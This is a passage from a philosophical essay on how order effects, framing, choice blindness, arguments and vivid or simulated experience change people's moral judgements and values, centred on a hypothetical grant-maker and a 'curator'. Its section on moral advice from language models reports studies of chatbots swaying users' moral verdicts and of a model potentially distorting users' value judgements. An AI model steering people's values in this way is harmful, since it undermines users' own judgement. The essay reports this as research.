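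The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted. The *doctrine of double effect* holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a foreseen side effect of one. It would explain why you may flip the switch but not push the man. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that at the end of the questionnaire, when everyone had seen the same cases, 62 per cent of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, against 46 per cent of those who saw Push first. When the experimenters ordered two pairs of cases so that both favoured endorsing the doctrine, 70 per cent endorsed it, against 28 per cent when both orders favoured rejecting it. Among people with a philosophy PhD who specialised or claimed competence in ethics, the gap was similar, at 62 against 29 per cent.

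A reader objected under Schwitzgebel's post that some philosophers think we should work out principles from our judgements about cases, so the respondents may only have been doing ethics properly. Schwitzgebel replied that someone can rationalise their way to a true principle, but that if whether people endorse a principle depends on the order of the cases, the principle can't be what produced their judgements. I think both points are right. Reasoning from cases to a principle can be sound even when the judgements it starts from depend on the order in which the cases happened to appear. A lecturer who opens a course with Push could then leave more students rejecting double effect than one who opens with Switch, even if both use the same reading list.

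Three years later, the same pair tested whether the effect would persist under conditions meant to reduce it. For *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each rated Switch and one other case, either Push or a variant called Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

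| Case | Mean rating when shown first | Mean rating when shown second | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

The last column gives the difference in standard deviations. The average for Switch shifted substantially, by a whole point, from mildly good to mildly bad.

Half the participants had to wait fifteen seconds before answering each question. They were told to consider arguments on both sides and to think about how they would respond to other versions of the case. They took about twice as long, but the order effect didn't shrink. It was also no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it, or said they had held a stable opinion about it beforehand. Among ethics specialists, 26 per cent rated the two cases alike when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second.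 This shift was larger than among other philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance. A reminder helped Enke's participants allow for hidden numbers, but a general instruction to reflect didn't reduce the order effect here, perhaps because it didn't specify what to look for.

Wording had an even larger effect than order. Philosophers were asked to choose between a safe and a risky plan for handling a disaster. When the plans were described by how many people would "die", 79 per cent chose the risky one, compared with only 32 per cent when equivalent plans were described by how many would "be saved".

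The result about principles did not replicate. This time 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing Switch first and 62 per cent after seeing it second, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original result. The new questionnaire differed from the old one in several ways, and only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original without already knowing about the earlier research, too few for a proper comparison. The choice between Push and Drop somewhat affected views on a different principle, about whether harming someone face to face is better or worse than harming them impersonally. So order reliably changes judgements about some cases, but it is unclear how often it also changes judgements about general principles. Both studies took all their measurements in one sitting, so neither shows whether a philosopher who rejected double effect still rejected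 it a month later.

### Defending a view you never held

A curator can also change people's answers by misleading them about what they already think. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles and the rest rated current issues, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail to fight terrorism. A lightly glued slip of paper then peeled off the first page, exposing versions of some statements with the meaning reversed. "Forbidden" had become "permitted", for instance, but the ratings were unchanged. The experimenter asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of which now meant the opposite of what the person had said.

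Participants corrected just under half of the reversed answers or said afterwards that something had felt wrong about them. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one reversal. Three raters read the transcripts without knowing which answers were reversed, and they unanimously judged that 53 per cent of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swapped choice *choice blindness*.

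The undetected reversals moved people's answers by 4.4 points on average. Even among the most extreme answers, 1 or 9, almost a third of the reversals went unnoticed. People who said they had strong moral views were no better at spotting the switch, but politically active people noticed more of the reversals on current issues.

One reading of this result is that people see considerations on both sides of most moral questions, and their rating records which side seemed stronger at the time. Someone who can see the case for privacy and the case for security can sincerely defend either answer. A more drastic reading is that the participants had no real attitudes to begin with. Hall and colleagues resist this because it would mean that half the population has no opinion on the most prominent moral questions in the news. The experimenters explained the trick straight afterwards, so this study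 could not show whether the new view would have lasted.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked students at Lund University about policies on schools, health care and the environment. The students answered on a tablet that secretly moved two of their answers across the midpoint of the scale, and they weren't told about this until a week later. Some only had to confirm their answers, while others also had to give reasons for them. In both experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, attitudes were still shifted towards the false answers about a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given reasons.

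These participants supplied the arguments themselves after being misled about their own opinions, and the arguments seem to have helped the change last. Nobody had argued with them or given them any new fact about schools. The method relies on deception, so it goes beyond what a curator of true observations may do. But a curator can get someone to argue for a position without deception, as a teacher does by openly assigning sides in a debate, although a student who knows that the side was assigned may be less inclined to adopt it. However, in a similar experiment on preferences between faces, which Strandberg and colleagues cite, the effect had gone after a week. Someone can also change their mind about who should run Swedish schools without changing what they want schools to achieve.

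### Arguments for giving to charity

Donations are a better sign of what people care about than ratings, because giving costs money. Schwitzgebel and two other philosophers tried several times to write arguments that would increase donations. Schwitzgebel recounts in Nautilus that people who read moving stories about children whom charities had rescued gave more than people who read part of a school physics text, but people who read arguments that giving is good or a duty never did.

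Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) had more success in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*. Their argument followed Peter Singer's comparison between distant poverty and a child drowning in a shallow pond. They added that evolution may explain why we favour nearby victims, and that this gives us a reason to distrust the preference. In a preregistered experiment, the argument raised donations, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of a picture of a single child in need.

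Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspected that the earlier arguments had been poor, so they held a contest to find better ones. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* describes the results. The researchers collected 90 arguments, picked five that looked promising and tested them on 2,161 online participants, each of whom had a chance of receiving a $10 bonus and could give part of it away. Participants who read the arguments gave about $1 more on average than those who read the control text, and expressed more favourable attitudes to giving. A second study tested all 90 arguments on 8,982 people.

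Some arguments raise donations, at least immediately, but it is harder to say which part of them has this effect. In the winning entry, Singer and Matthew Lindauer tell the reader that a $25 treatment can stop a child in a poor country from going blind. They ask how much the reader would pay to save their own child's sight, perhaps $25,000 or more, and then observe that a stranger's child must matter more than a thousandth as much. The last step is an argument in the strict sense. But the reader has also learned the price of treatment and imagined their own child going blind, and either could explain the extra dollar. Someone who already cared about blind children but hadn't known that treatment was so cheap would give more without any change in values.

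### Teaching the ethics of meat

The best behavioural evidence on moral argument comes from students' campus food purchases. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each group read an article, could watch a video, and spent fifty minutes in discussion. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group.

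The same three researchers repeated the exercise with 730 students in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021). Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent. Among the 113 students with usable receipts, meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of the larger purchases, while it held steady among 226 students who hadn't taken the class. This comparison is weaker than the first because the researchers didn't randomly assign students to the two groups. Half of those taught also watched footage from factory farms, which made no detectable difference to their opinions. This suggests that the reading and discussion were enough to change students' minds.

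Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023) followed undergraduates for three years after a single talk on meat, climate change and health. Those who heard the talk cut the share of their meals containing meat by 5.6 percentage points compared with a control group, and showed no sign of returning to their old habits. But this is little evidence of a change in values, because a student who already cares about the climate and her own health needs only new information to eat less meat. The ethics classes provide better evidence, since students changed their minds about whether eating meat is wrong. Even there, the reading described conditions on farms as well as arguing about them, so some students may have applied an existing dislike of cruelty to facts they hadn't known.

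### Moral advice from language models

Many people now ask chatbots moral questions. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested whether AI advice changes people's moral judgements, and whether the reasons given for it contribute to any change. In one of the everyday dilemmas it used, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who will pay $300. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

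In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that GPT-4o had written. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. It made no difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second, 490 people answered a dilemma, chatted with a real model, then saw advice on the dilemma and answered again. For some participants, the researchers had told the model to be useless, and it advised one person with idle teammates to try interpretive dance and potted plants. Participants rated this version far lower than the good one, yet its advice on the dilemma shifted their answers about as much.

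The third experiment, with 663 people, casts doubt on whether these results show people weighing reasons on their merits. All participants received a selfish recommendation, accompanied by sensible reasons, absurd reasons (laptops become sentient and resent being sold cheaply), or a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The recommendation without reasons made answers about 7 points more selfish, and adding sensible reasons had no detectable further effect. The recommendation with absurd reasons made answers about 7 points more generous. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong.

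That reading is plausible, but the choice of dilemmas may have helped to produce the result. It is obvious why a person would prefer $300 to $200, so good reasons for taking the money could add little. Participants did say that the advice with sensible reasons raised more considerations they hadn't thought of, which counts somewhat against this explanation. An argument with a surprising step, like the comparison between the dog and the pig, would be a fairer test of whether reasons matter. The researchers also measured all the changes within one session, and a person who decides that the uncle should lose the laptop has not necessarily come to care less about promises.

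The evidence for longer-lasting effects of AI persuasion comes from factual beliefs. Landes and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and others in which short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 per cent, and the reduction had not changed significantly two months later. Changes to a preference for one's family may not last as long, because such a preference can't be refuted with facts the way a conspiracy theory can.

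Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied ordinary use instead. In *Who's in Charge?*, they used automated classifiers on about 1.5 million conversations with Claude to look for signs that the model might be displacing users' own judgement. One category was the distortion of value judgements, as when a user asks whether a partner's behaviour is wrong and adopts the model's verdict. The classifiers found a severe potential for this in roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations. That is rare, but across millions of conversations it would still affect many people. The figure measures risk as it appears in a transcript. It doesn't show what users valued before or afterwards, or whether a friend's advice would have influenced them as much.

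### Shared values and shared assumptions on r/ChangeMyView

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Two 2026 papers use the same archive of these debates to examine what successful challengers have in common with the people they persuade. Both studies are correlational because nobody randomly assigned challengers or arguments.

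Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, had a language model rate each comment on 19 values, such as achievement and concern for all people. They then measured how far apart the poster and the challenger were on the values both had expressed. The distance over the whole conversation predicted whether the poster awarded a delta, with odds about a third lower for each standard deviation of distance. The distance in the opening exchange didn't predict this. Posters were also slightly more likely to award a delta to challengers who expressed similar values in other threads, with odds about 8 per cent lower for each standard deviation of distance.

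The researchers suggest that successful challengers increasingly appeal to what the poster cares about. But persuasion could also have produced the similarity in the larger result, because the measure covers everything both people said, and a poster who has been persuaded may start to sound like the challenger. Successful conversations were also longer, and the analysis doesn't adjust for length. The link with values the challenger expressed in other discussions avoids the first problem but is much weaker.

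Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View*, start from a Bayesian model. Evidence E bears on a background assumption M, which in turn bears on the disputed claim P. Two people who agree about how P depends on M will differ over P, after seeing the evidence, by

[P(P | M) − P(P | not M)] × (the difference between their credences in M).

Let P be the claim that pigs dread pain, and M the assumption that an animal's behaviour is a good guide to its feelings. Suppose both viewers of a film think P has probability 0.8 if M is true and 0.2 if it isn't. If one leaves with credence 0.9 in M and the other with 0.4, their credences in P are 0.74 and 0.44. If a conversation about animal behaviour then raises the second viewer's credence in M to 0.7, the gap between their credences in P falls from 0.30 to 0.12 without either of them observing any more pigs.

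The paper goes too far when it states that bringing people closer together on M before they see the evidence always reduces their later disagreement in proportion. Suppose the evidence is nine times as likely if M is true as if it is false. Two people who start by giving M probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 end up about 0.06 apart, while two who start closer together, at 0.2 and 0.1, end up about 0.19 apart. Later disagreement is sure to shrink if one person moves towards another who stays put, though not necessarily in proportion. The basic idea still holds, and it resembles the condition that a curator can use a fact only on someone who treats it as relevant.

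To test the idea, Freeborn and colleagues had a language model label the rhetorical strategies in 3,051 debates. Conceding a point was the strongest predictor of a delta (a coefficient of +0.86), followed by showing empathy (+0.39). Deflecting (−0.48), challenging the poster's assumptions (−0.37) and, more weakly, using logic and evidence (−0.16) predicted failure. One successful challenger was replying to someone who preferred a well-paid dull job to a badly paid pleasant one. The challenger first agreed that money matters up to a point, then argued that it matters less beyond that point.

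This pattern is consistent with the model, but also with other explanations. Polite people may be more persuasive, and a challenger may find it easier to concede a point to someone who is already wavering. The analysis doesn't control for topic or reply length, and its labels record whether a challenger conceded something, not whether the poster's background assumptions changed.

### Changed answers and changed values

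A delta records a change of view only on the day it is given, and most of the experiments also ended within minutes of the influence. The longer ones mostly measured opinions about policy, beliefs about facts, or purchases. None of the experiments establishes that an argument gave people a lasting new ultimate value.

Long-stable attitudes are not evidence that values resist argument. Strandberg and colleagues describe surveys in which people kept the same party allegiance for almost four decades. But most people keep similar friends and news sources for years, and this steady input would keep even malleable attitudes stable. The surveys are therefore compatible with the answers that flipped in a park, and they don't show that people would have kept their allegiance if a curator had selected different input for them.

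Researchers could test for value change by checking whether a new attitude spreads to other issues. If a class on meat leads a student to care about animals for their own sake, she should also become less willing to buy leather or support painful experiments on mice, even if no one mentions them. If she has only learned that one campus supplier treats its pigs badly, she should go back to eating pork when the supplier changes. Researchers could also give people ten awkward implications of a single principle, one a week, and see whether the tenth moves them as much as the first. This would help show whether people learn to expect such implications quickly enough to stop a curator from gradually weakening their commitment to the principle.

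## How vivid and simulated experience changes what an agent values

Adding factory-farm footage to the class on meat ethics had no detectable further effect. Yet people often say that living through something changed what they cared about when reading about it had not. For example, a surgeon who has known for twenty years that patients like explanations may start to care whether doctors explain things only after becoming a patient.

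Suppose the grant-maker has read that a sow in a crate can't turn round. A curator then gives her an hour in a headset that simulates being the sow, and afterwards she wants to fund animal welfare. She may have learned what confinement is like, she may just be thinking about it more, or she may have acquired an aversion that would have formed whether or not the crate was bad.

### Informing, directing attention and conditioning

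An experience *informs* an agent when the agent learns from it what something is like. The philosopher Frank Jackson (1982) imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived only in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn something. Philosophers dispute whether she learns a fact or gains an ability to recognise and imagine red, but either could matter to someone deciding how much an outcome is worth.

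To isolate the effect of learning what an experience is like, imagine a health official who has never felt nausea but has read everything about it and thought of little else for a month. She agrees to feel it for an hour, after taking a pill that prevents any lasting aversion. If she then spends more on anti-sickness drugs, neither attention nor aversion explains the change, so it must be because she learned what nausea is like.

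An experience *directs attention* when it makes an agent give more weight to something it already knows and cares about. Suppose a man who has broken his leg three times watches a film of somebody breaking a leg. He learns nothing new, but for the rest of the afternoon he would prefer the council to spend its money on road safety rather than the library. By morning he prefers the library again. Sinhababu explains many lapses of self-control this way. In Miyazono's summary of the account, a vivid representation of an object strengthens the effects of desires the person already has. For instance, seeing Facebook on a screen makes an existing desire for Facebook harder to resist.

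An experience *conditions* an agent when it makes the agent like or fear a thing regardless of the thing's merits. The psychologist Martin Seligman once ate steak with sauce béarnaise and fell ill that night. A colleague had the same stomach flu, and Seligman's wife, who had eaten the same meal, was well, so he knew the sauce hadn't made him ill. He still couldn't stand it for years. If he had already eaten the sauce a hundred times and nobody had ever mentioned it again, he would have had nothing to learn about its taste and no reminder to direct his attention to it, but the disgust would have remained.

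The three effects usually occur together, but later events should affect them differently. If the curator admits that the simulation was inaccurate and that real crates feel quite different, the grant-maker should drop whatever she thought she had learned from it. A conditioned aversion may well persist even after she hears this. An effect of attention should fade by itself, or end when she starts attending to something else.

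Informing fits Jeffrey's model if we let the grant-maker be unsure what a crate is like and divide the possible worlds by what it is like in them. Her experience in the headset is then evidence, and she can't expect it to raise her estimate on average. This limit doesn't apply to attention and conditioning, because they are not evidence. She and the curator might both know that an hour in the headset makes nearly everyone keener on animal grants. In principle she could subtract the predictable part of the change afterwards, but she would need to know how much of her new feeling was information, and it is hard to see how she could tell by introspection.

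### Vividness as a test of desires

Some philosophers judge what a person should want by what they would want after vividly considering the facts. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a procedure he called *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person repeatedly pictures the facts relevant to a desire, as vividly as possible and at the right moment. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, explains that Brandt excluded anything else that might bring in somebody's values, including the therapist's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced relaxation. On Brandt's account, a desire is rational if and only if it would survive this treatment. He proposed replacing talk of what is good with talk of what it is rational to desire.

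The procedure is meant to work on desires for things wanted for their own sake. A man bitten by a terrier at four may still fear every dog at forty. He knows that most dogs are harmless, but this knowledge has had little effect on his fear. If he keeps picturing friendly dogs in detail and nothing bad happens, the fear should weaken. His fear is a simple case of generalising from an untypical example, which Brandt counted among the common sources of mistaken desires. The treatment uses new conditioning to undo the old, which seems harmless as long as the man pictures dogs as they usually behave, but dangerous if someone else chooses what he pictures.

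Sennett objects that Brandt's test passes desires it ought to fail. A compulsive eater may understand every danger and keep eating, and an alcoholic may keep drinking after losing a job and a family. Brandt accepted that desires learned too early and too firmly to change would count as rational. Sennett suggests that a three-way division might be more natural, in which "rational" applies only to desires that the treatment would create or strengthen, and "non-rational" to those it leaves untouched. This gives the alcoholic's craving a better label, but it also means that the test can't be used to judge the craving, however vivid the facts.

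David Lewis gave imagination a similar role. *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) proposes that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, valuing something means desiring to desire it, and the ideal condition is the fullest possible *imaginative acquaintance* with it. To find out whether a life of solitude is a value, you imagine living it as thoroughly as you can and see whether you want to want it. Defining valuing as a desire to desire helps the theory handle addiction, because an addict who knows all about heroin may crave it and wish they didn't. The definition helps less if the drug also changes what the addict wishes to want.

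### The same fact in words and pictures

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, describes a patient who draws on logic and the science of the day to represent to himself, repeatedly and vividly, every item of information that could affect his desires. Velleman objects that this procedure doesn't settle what the patient will want, because a person can represent the same fact in words, images or diagrams, and these can affect desire differently.

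The grant-maker might learn that a crate is 60 centimetres wide from a number, a scale drawing, a photograph taken from above or a headset showing the view from the height of the sow's eyes. All four convey the width correctly, but if the drawing leaves the grant-maker indifferent and the headset doesn't, Brandt has to say which is the proper representation. Wording alone had a similar effect on the philosophers who chose between disaster plans, though both descriptions were accurate.

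He could answer that the more vivid one is, since he asked for ideal vividness. But *Two kinds of imaginative vividness* argues that philosophers should stop treating vividness as a single notion. An imaginative experience can be vivid in the sense that it engages our emotions, and a mental image can be vivid in the sense that it is accurate. A child's crayon drawing of a burning house could engage our emotions without being very accurate. We can't use the emotional kind as the standard without begging the question, because we wanted to find out whether our emotions are responding correctly. Accuracy is a better standard, but the scale drawing is already accurate.

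Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), adds that full awareness can be unhelpful. A person who kept vividly in mind what happens inside other people's digestive tracts might be unable to eat in company. There would still be nothing wrong with wanting to eat with others, even though everything the person pictured was true.

Brandt's defenders could weaken his view by calling a desire rational if it survives every accurate representation of the facts, irrational if it survives none, and undecided otherwise. Someone who wants to drink a glass of bleach because they think it is water would presumably lose that desire under any accurate representation. But the undecided cases would include many that matter to a curator, who can choose between the drawing and the headset without misstating anything.

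### Comparing lives from the inside

Choosing between whole lives raises a further difficulty for theories on which what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would want for you. Rosati (1995) criticises these theories in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, beginning with the common thought that we could choose well if we had enough information about all our possible lives at once. David Sobel had attacked this idea a year earlier in his own criticism of the theories, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*.

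Sobel's argument relies on two claims: that you can't properly evaluate some lives without experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can prevent you from experiencing another without bias. Suppose a woman wants to know whether she would be better off as a nun in an enclosed order or as a touring musician. If she tours for fifty years and then enters the convent, she may find the silence a relief or a torment, but she won't experience it as someone who entered at nineteen does. If she enters the convent first, that will change how touring seems to her. Ten lives can be experienced in 3,628,800 different orders, and nothing guarantees that every order would lead her to rank the lives the same way.

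Sobel considers wiping a person's memory between lives and restoring all of it at the end. *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*, an essay co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88, describes the problems Sobel sees with this. Suddenly remembering life as a nun, along with every other life, may be quite unlike having been a nun. The process might also drive the person mad. We could insist on a version of her that stays sane, but perhaps anyone who could stay sane through it would be too unlike her to speak for her. And after living some superb life, she might judge her actual one not worth living, just as people sometimes judge life after a serious brain injury not worth living because they compare it with what they have lost.

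Rosati's argument concerns the character of the person judging between lives. Living a life changes your tastes in a way that eating liquorice ice cream doesn't, so choosing between lives differs from choosing between ice creams. Norlin (1995), a review of Rosati's paper, contrasts a life of sympathetic attention to others with one of resolute obtuseness. A normal person has to be a certain sort of person already to appreciate either life fully. A judge who could appreciate both would have to be so "chameleon-like" that they had no personality left with which to prefer one to the other. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, accepts the objection as Sobel and Rosati put it, because being fully informed would require someone to occupy conflicting points of view at once.

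Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that such a judge is hard to imagine. We could also ask less of the judge, for instance that she know only as much as she is capable of knowing. The essayist gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, argues that Sobel's case depends on requiring a judge who never makes mistakes. If we allow some error, we can use much simpler methods. One that gwern describes, from a thesis by Stephen Campbell, compares lives two at a time and uses a points system to deal with near ties. The ranking would be roughly accurate, which is all we expect when people rank ice creams.

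Another reply replaces the single judge who lives every life with a parliament. In the model described in the essay by crazy88 and a co-author, many versions of the woman, each of whom has lived a different life, vote and trade with one another, so nobody needs amnesia. But no member has the experience to compare her life with all the others, and the outcome depends on which versions are included. If most of the possible lives would drive her insane, a randomly selected parliament could consist mostly of insane members.

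One could also deny that living a life qualifies you to judge it. A commenter on that essay says their addicted self would think heroin an excellent idea, and they don't want that opinion to count as a reason to start. Anton Tupa, another writer gwern discusses, goes further and doubts that knowing what something is like amounts to evaluating it. That seems too strong for nausea, which is bad mostly because of how it feels. It is more plausible for heroin, which also changes the person judging it.

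These replies are more useful to theories of well-being than to someone facing a curator. A ranking with random errors may be good enough to define what is good for a person. But if the errors depend on the order in which she lived the lives, whoever sets that order can choose which errors she makes.

Even a well-informed judge may not have authority over the person she advises. Shemmer imagines that a man's fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion, which the information permits but doesn't require. The convert wants him to convert too, but he can reasonably decline. Rosati similarly objects that a person may not care what her informed self wants for her if the two have different concerns. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are also part of her motivation, so the informed self can appeal to the kind of person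 she wants to become. This reply works for someone who already wants to be more sympathetic, but it gives someone who is content to be obtuse no reason to listen.

### Choosing an experience that will change the chooser

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) considers people who have to decide whether to have an experience before they know what it is like. An experience is *epistemically* transformative if you can't know what it is like until you have it, and *personally* transformative if it changes what you care about. Tasting a new fruit may be only epistemically transformative, while becoming a parent can be both. Ammann gives immersion in an unfamiliar culture and a near-death experience as other examples.

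Paul's best-known example is the choice of whether to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say it is marvellous and that a human can't understand. You can't work out for yourself how good it would be, and their enthusiasm might only show that being a vampire appeals to those who already are.

To choose by expected value, you have to assign a value to each outcome. If that value is supposed to reflect what the outcome will be like for you, you have no basis for assigning it when the experience is epistemically transformative. A personally transformative experience raises a different problem, because it changes your values and so the same outcome can have one value before the experience and another after it. Suppose a woman without children values life as a parent at 2 and life without children at 6, but would value being a parent at 9 if she had a child. She should remain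 childless if she goes by her present values, but she should have the child if she judges each life by the values she would have in it, since 9 is more than 6.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), would have her take a weighted average of her present and future values. If she gives her present values a weight of w, parenthood is worth 2w + 9(1 − w), which exceeds 6 when w is below 3/7, or about 0.43. The method gives her a definite answer once she has a weight, but it assumes that a unit of value means the same to her before and after becoming a parent. That is as hard to establish for two selves as it is for two moral views.

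Others have suggested that she consult surveys of parents. Paul doesn't deny that these are evidence, but thinks that relying on them alone means giving up the ordinary idea of choosing a life by imagining what it would be like to live it. The prospective parent may also differ from the average respondent in ways she can't yet detect. Paul suggests that she can instead choose whether to discover a new way of living and the preferences that come with it. Wanting to make that discovery is a coherent reason but a weak one, because it applies equally to becoming a vampire and to many experiences nobody should try.

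Surveys seem more useful than Paul allows when the question is partly factual. Someone who wants to know whether they will sleep, have money or keep their friends doesn't need to know what parenthood is like. But later approval is poor evidence that a change was good when the experience produces the approval. A curator who offers a transformative simulation can truthfully report that everyone who went through it was glad, even if it changed them for the worse.

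### Working towards a value one does not yet have

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who change their values more gradually and on purpose. An aspirant tries to acquire a value she can't yet fully appreciate. In Ammann's summary, someone may want to enjoy haute cuisine before she can, or try to become courageous without yet seeing everything good about courage. Callard says such people act on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good".

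Callard calls a person's reasons for trying to acquire a new value *proleptic*, meaning that they look ahead to a value the person only partly grasps. Somebody who starts going to string quartets can't hear much in the music yet, so it can't be her whole reason for going. Impressing people can't be her whole reason either, or she would be satisfied once they were impressed. She takes her boredom in the second movement as a sign that she is missing something. As she learns to follow the music, she better understands why she came, and her reason changes. Callard regards this as rational even though the listener couldn't have justified the whole process in terms of what she valued at the start.

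This answers part of Paul's problem, because a person need not adopt a new set of values all at once with no idea what they are like. She can try a little, see more, and stop if it seems worthless. It doesn't show that the values she ends up with are good. A recruit to a cult may also feel that he glimpses something, blame his doubts on his own immaturity and find each stage confirmed by the last. An aspirant treats her failure to see the point as her own shortcoming, and she is sometimes wrong. Whoever chooses her concerts or her scriptures also has a lot of influence over which values she develops.

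An hour in a headset differs from this mainly in how fast it works and who controls it. The grant-maker could aspire to understand animals better and use the headset as one lesson among many. If the curator puts it on her instead, her values will have changed before she can compare the change with anything.

### What virtual reality has done to people's attitudes

Herrera and colleagues (2018) ran the most direct test of simulated experience so far, in two experiments on homelessness with more than 500 people in total. Some participants used a virtual reality headset to act out losing a job, selling possessions to pay the rent, sleeping in a car and guarding a bag on a night bus. Others read a narrative and imagined the same events happening to them. The two groups reported similar empathy, but in the first experiment 82 per cent of the headset group signed a petition for affordable housing,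 against 67 per cent of the readers. The headset group's attitudes towards homeless people also stayed more positive over eight weeks.

The second experiment added a version on an ordinary computer screen and a group who read only facts. Of the headset group, 85 per cent signed the petition, compared with 63 per cent of those who read the narrative and 66 per cent of those who used the screen. All the perspective-taking groups reported more empathy than the group who read facts. However, the paper's summary claims only that the headset group signed more often than the narrative and screen groups, not more often than the facts group. That makes it hard to attribute the signatures to a special effect of living through an event. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and people who have just tried impressive technology may want to please those who built it.

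Ahn and colleagues (2016) tested a situation closer to the grant-maker's case. In three experiments with 228 people, participants either took on the body of an animal, such as a cow, in virtual reality or watched the experience on video. Those who used the headset felt more connected to nature, and this was associated with greater involvement with nature that lasted a week. The effects were small to moderate, and the researchers did not measure whether participants ate less beef.

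Later reviews are less encouraging about virtual reality. Martingano, Herrera and Konrath (2021) combined 43 studies with 5,644 participants and found that it increased emotional empathy, meaning feelings of compassion, but not cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what another person thinks and feels. It did no better than cheaper methods such as reading about people and imagining their experiences. Ventura and colleagues (2020) had found roughly the opposite, that virtual reality improved perspective-taking but not empathy, but they covered far fewer studies, so the larger review deserves more weight. If the larger review is right, headsets arouse feeling without improving people's understanding of others, which fits an explanation based on attention or conditioning better than one based on information.

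A simulation can also mislead people even when it reproduces sensations accurately. Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015) had people simulate blindness and then judge what blind people can do. These participants rated blind people as less capable of working and living independently than comparison groups did. Wearing a blindfold gives an accurate idea of the first few minutes of being blind, but it is an unrepresentative sample of a blind person's life because it leaves out the skills that blind people acquire over years.

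These studies mostly measured attitudes and feelings, and the follow-ups lasted weeks. They don't show that a simulation gave anyone a new ultimate value. A person who signed the housing petition may always have cared about people in trouble, and the simulation may only have made them think of the homeless.

### Ten true lives

A curator could take unrepresentative samples much further by selecting whole lives. Suppose the grant-maker now accepts that animal suffering matters, and wants to know how much good a grant to improve conditions for a fixed number of sows would do. She values improving a bad life at 4 units and improving a tolerable one at 1 unit. She estimates that 30 per cent of the sows have bad lives and the rest have tolerable ones, so the grant is worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 units per sow. The same money given to people would be worth 3 on this scale.

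The curator has accurate recordings of thousands of sows' lives. He picks ten bad lives and has the agent experience a condensed version of each, in which every detail is true.

She learns from the experience that a bad life is worse than she had realised, and she raises the value of improving one from 4 to 6. She also has ten more examples of how sows live, all of them bad. Suppose her estimate of 30 per cent carried as much weight as ten earlier cases, three of which were bad. If she treats the new examples as a fair sample, she now has thirteen bad lives out of twenty and raises her estimate to 65 per cent. If she allows for the selection, her estimate stays at 30 per cent, as it did with the film cut from forty clips.

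| What she does | Estimated share of bad lives | Value of improving a bad life | Value of pig grant | Grant goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 4 | 1.90 | People |
| Lives through all ten and corrects for selection | 0.30 | 6 | 2.50 | People |
| Reads written summaries and ignores selection | 0.65 | 4 | 2.95 | People |
| Lives through all ten and ignores selection | 0.65 | 6 | 4.25 | Animals |

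Vividness alone adds 0.6 to the value of the grant and selection alone adds 1.05, and neither is enough to change her decision. Together they add 2.35, because she multiplies an inflated number of bad lives by a higher value for each. If she moves her estimate only halfway back, to 47.5 per cent, the grant is still worth about 3.4, which is enough to change her decision. Enke's participants also corrected about halfway on average, even though they had only a few numbers to average.

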